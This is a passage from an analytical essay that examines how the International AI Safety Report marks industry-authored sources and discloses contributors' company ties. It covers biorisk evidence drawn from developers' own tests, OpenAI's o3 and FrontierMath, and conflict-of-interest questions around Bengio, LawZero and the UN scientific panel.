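A few asterisks appear to be missing or misplaced. The papers on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two biology models from Google DeepMind, have no asterisk, although the company's staff wrote most of both. A paper from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, has one. Correcting these mistakes brings the count to 19. Adding two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers that the rule leaves out, brings it to 21, or about a quarter.

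The rule also misses papers on which company staff are a minority. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, has no asterisk, and the section cites it three times for doubts about the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence. Its 13 authors include Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, and Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab. Three of the 2026 edition's writers, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, are also authors. Such collaborations are ordinary in AI research and don't make the paper wrong, but readers couldn't learn from the asterisks about this connection between a reviewing company and the writing team.

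The overall share doesn't show which findings depend on companies. The table below lists the sources for some of the main findings, with the Report's own asterisks.

| Finding in the biological and chemical section | Industry sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave people substantial help with harmless stand-ins for steps in acquiring a biological weapon | 1 | 0 |
| AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches do | 1 | 0 |
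| The best models approach or exceed experts on a range of relevant tests | 4 | 0 |
| Developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices | 5 | 0 |
| AI "co-scientists" can rediscover unpublished scientific findings | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier studies of people using AI found little or no benefit | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures | 0 | 1 |
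| Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards | 0 | 1 |

The first two findings come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which the company describes its tests of the models. The section cites this card eight times, twice as often as any other source.

These company findings mostly make the danger look greater, so the companies do not seem to be playing down the risk here. Without the findings, the section would have no study in which AI gave people substantial help with such tasks, and would be left with a RAND study that found no significant benefit.

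Companies still decide which tests to run and which results to publish. The International AI Safety Report also doesn't name Anthropic when it describes the company's study. It refers to the study as "a recently published real-world uplift study" (one that compares people who have AI with people who don't), so a reader has to notice the asterisk and look up the reference to learn that the developer tested its own models.

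The best reply is that the Report acknowledges the limits of this evidence, as the principles and procedures require. Bengio and colleagues write that larger studies are needed to confirm that AI helps more than the internet alone. They add that test results are reported in varying detail, that some are withheld because they are sensitive, and that it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. A box notes that weapons treaties and national security laws make such studies hard to run or publish. A later chapter covers what developers know that outsiders don't.

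The warnings in the biological and chemical section are useful, but none concerns the companies' commercial interest in the results. Bengio and colleagues do better in this respect on cyberattacks. In their summary of recent developments, they attribute the evidence of real attacks to "security analyses by AI companies" in the sentence itself, and in the section on cyberattacks they add that such reports rarely show whether AI caused a trend.

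Tucker and colleagues make a related criticism of a different body, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs. They argue that the panel can't call developers' self-assessment a weakness and then rely on developers' results without stating how it corrects for this. The Report does better because it marks industry sources with an asterisk, but its note on the symbol doesn't explain whether the writers gave those sources less weight.

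The Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 in the 2025 edition relied on company evidence even more directly. OpenAI had announced the model but not released it, so outsiders could not test it freely. Bengio nevertheless wrote that the results were evidence that AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that they could have profound implications for AI risks. He presented a chart of scores, including one on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The note doesn't mention that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to most of the problems, facts that its maker, the research group Epoch AI, acknowledged that same month.

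It does state other limits. Bengio wrote that there was no public information about o3's real-world capabilities and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. Leaving the results out would have been worse, because it would have made the Report out of date on the day it appeared. Researchers tested o3 themselves after its release, and the 94% result in the table comes from one of those tests. Outsiders can eventually check many company claims about a model, but not always before the Report is published.

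### Contributors with company ties

The Report identifies some company ties and leaves out others. The 2025 edition lists Hiroaki Kitano of the Expert Advisory Panel under "Sony Group Corporation". It lists Mexico's member, José Ramón López Portillo, under LobsterTel and the Philippines' member, Dominic Vincent Ligot, under CirroLytix. None of these companies is a frontier AI company. The 2026 edition refers readers to a website for the Panel's membership and names Kitano only in the suggested citation, without his affiliation.

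The entries for two Senior Advisers for 2025, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, note that they later joined companies, Fung at Meta and Adekanmbi at EqualyzAI. These notes are helpful but give no dates, so a reader can't tell how soon each move followed the work on the Report. Nothing suggests that either adviser favoured a future employer.

Listing one affiliation per person also leaves out other jobs, past and present. The 2025 edition lists Percy Liang, a Senior Adviser, under Stanford University, but Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. The 2026 edition lists the writer David Duvenaud under the University of Toronto, but Duvenaud had earlier led a team at Anthropic while on leave from the university. Neither tie was secret, and neither shows that the person's work on the Report was biased.

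Kahl, the critic who has dealt most directly with the Report's governance, focuses on Bengio's many roles rather than company influence. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund also supports a project he leads at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, with a grant of up to £697,756. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing who gets money, but it didn't answer a question about declarations of interest and whether members had stepped aside from decisions.

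Some of the fund's £27 million came from industry, which creates a possible but weak financial link between AI companies and LawZero, an organisation led by the Report's Chair, Bengio. The public figures don't show whose money went to LawZero. Kahl describes the matter as one for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio.

Criticism of the UN panel has been sharper. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's first report includes no declarations of members' interests, though they add that this is "not evidence of capture". According to Kahl, officials assessed members' declarations before nominating the members, and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Both accounts can be true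 if the declarations exist but are not public. Bengio has a role in both the UN panel and the Report, but the two have different members, funders and rules, so the panel's problems are not necessarily the Report's.

A ban on everyone with a company tie would be hard to defend because much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside the companies that build them, and researchers often move between companies and universities. Some of the UN panel's 40 members come from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels use private-sector insights "in ways that preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest".

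The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more specific remedy for the UN panel before its members were chosen. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. Companies would give their advice through a separate industry council that included both large developers and smaller firms, and civil society would have its own council.

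The Report could adopt a limit of three without much disruption, since it already separates company reviewers from writers. But the organisers would have to decide which ties count and ask contributors about them. Duvenaud, for example, would count towards the limit if the rule went back several years, but not if it covered only current employment.
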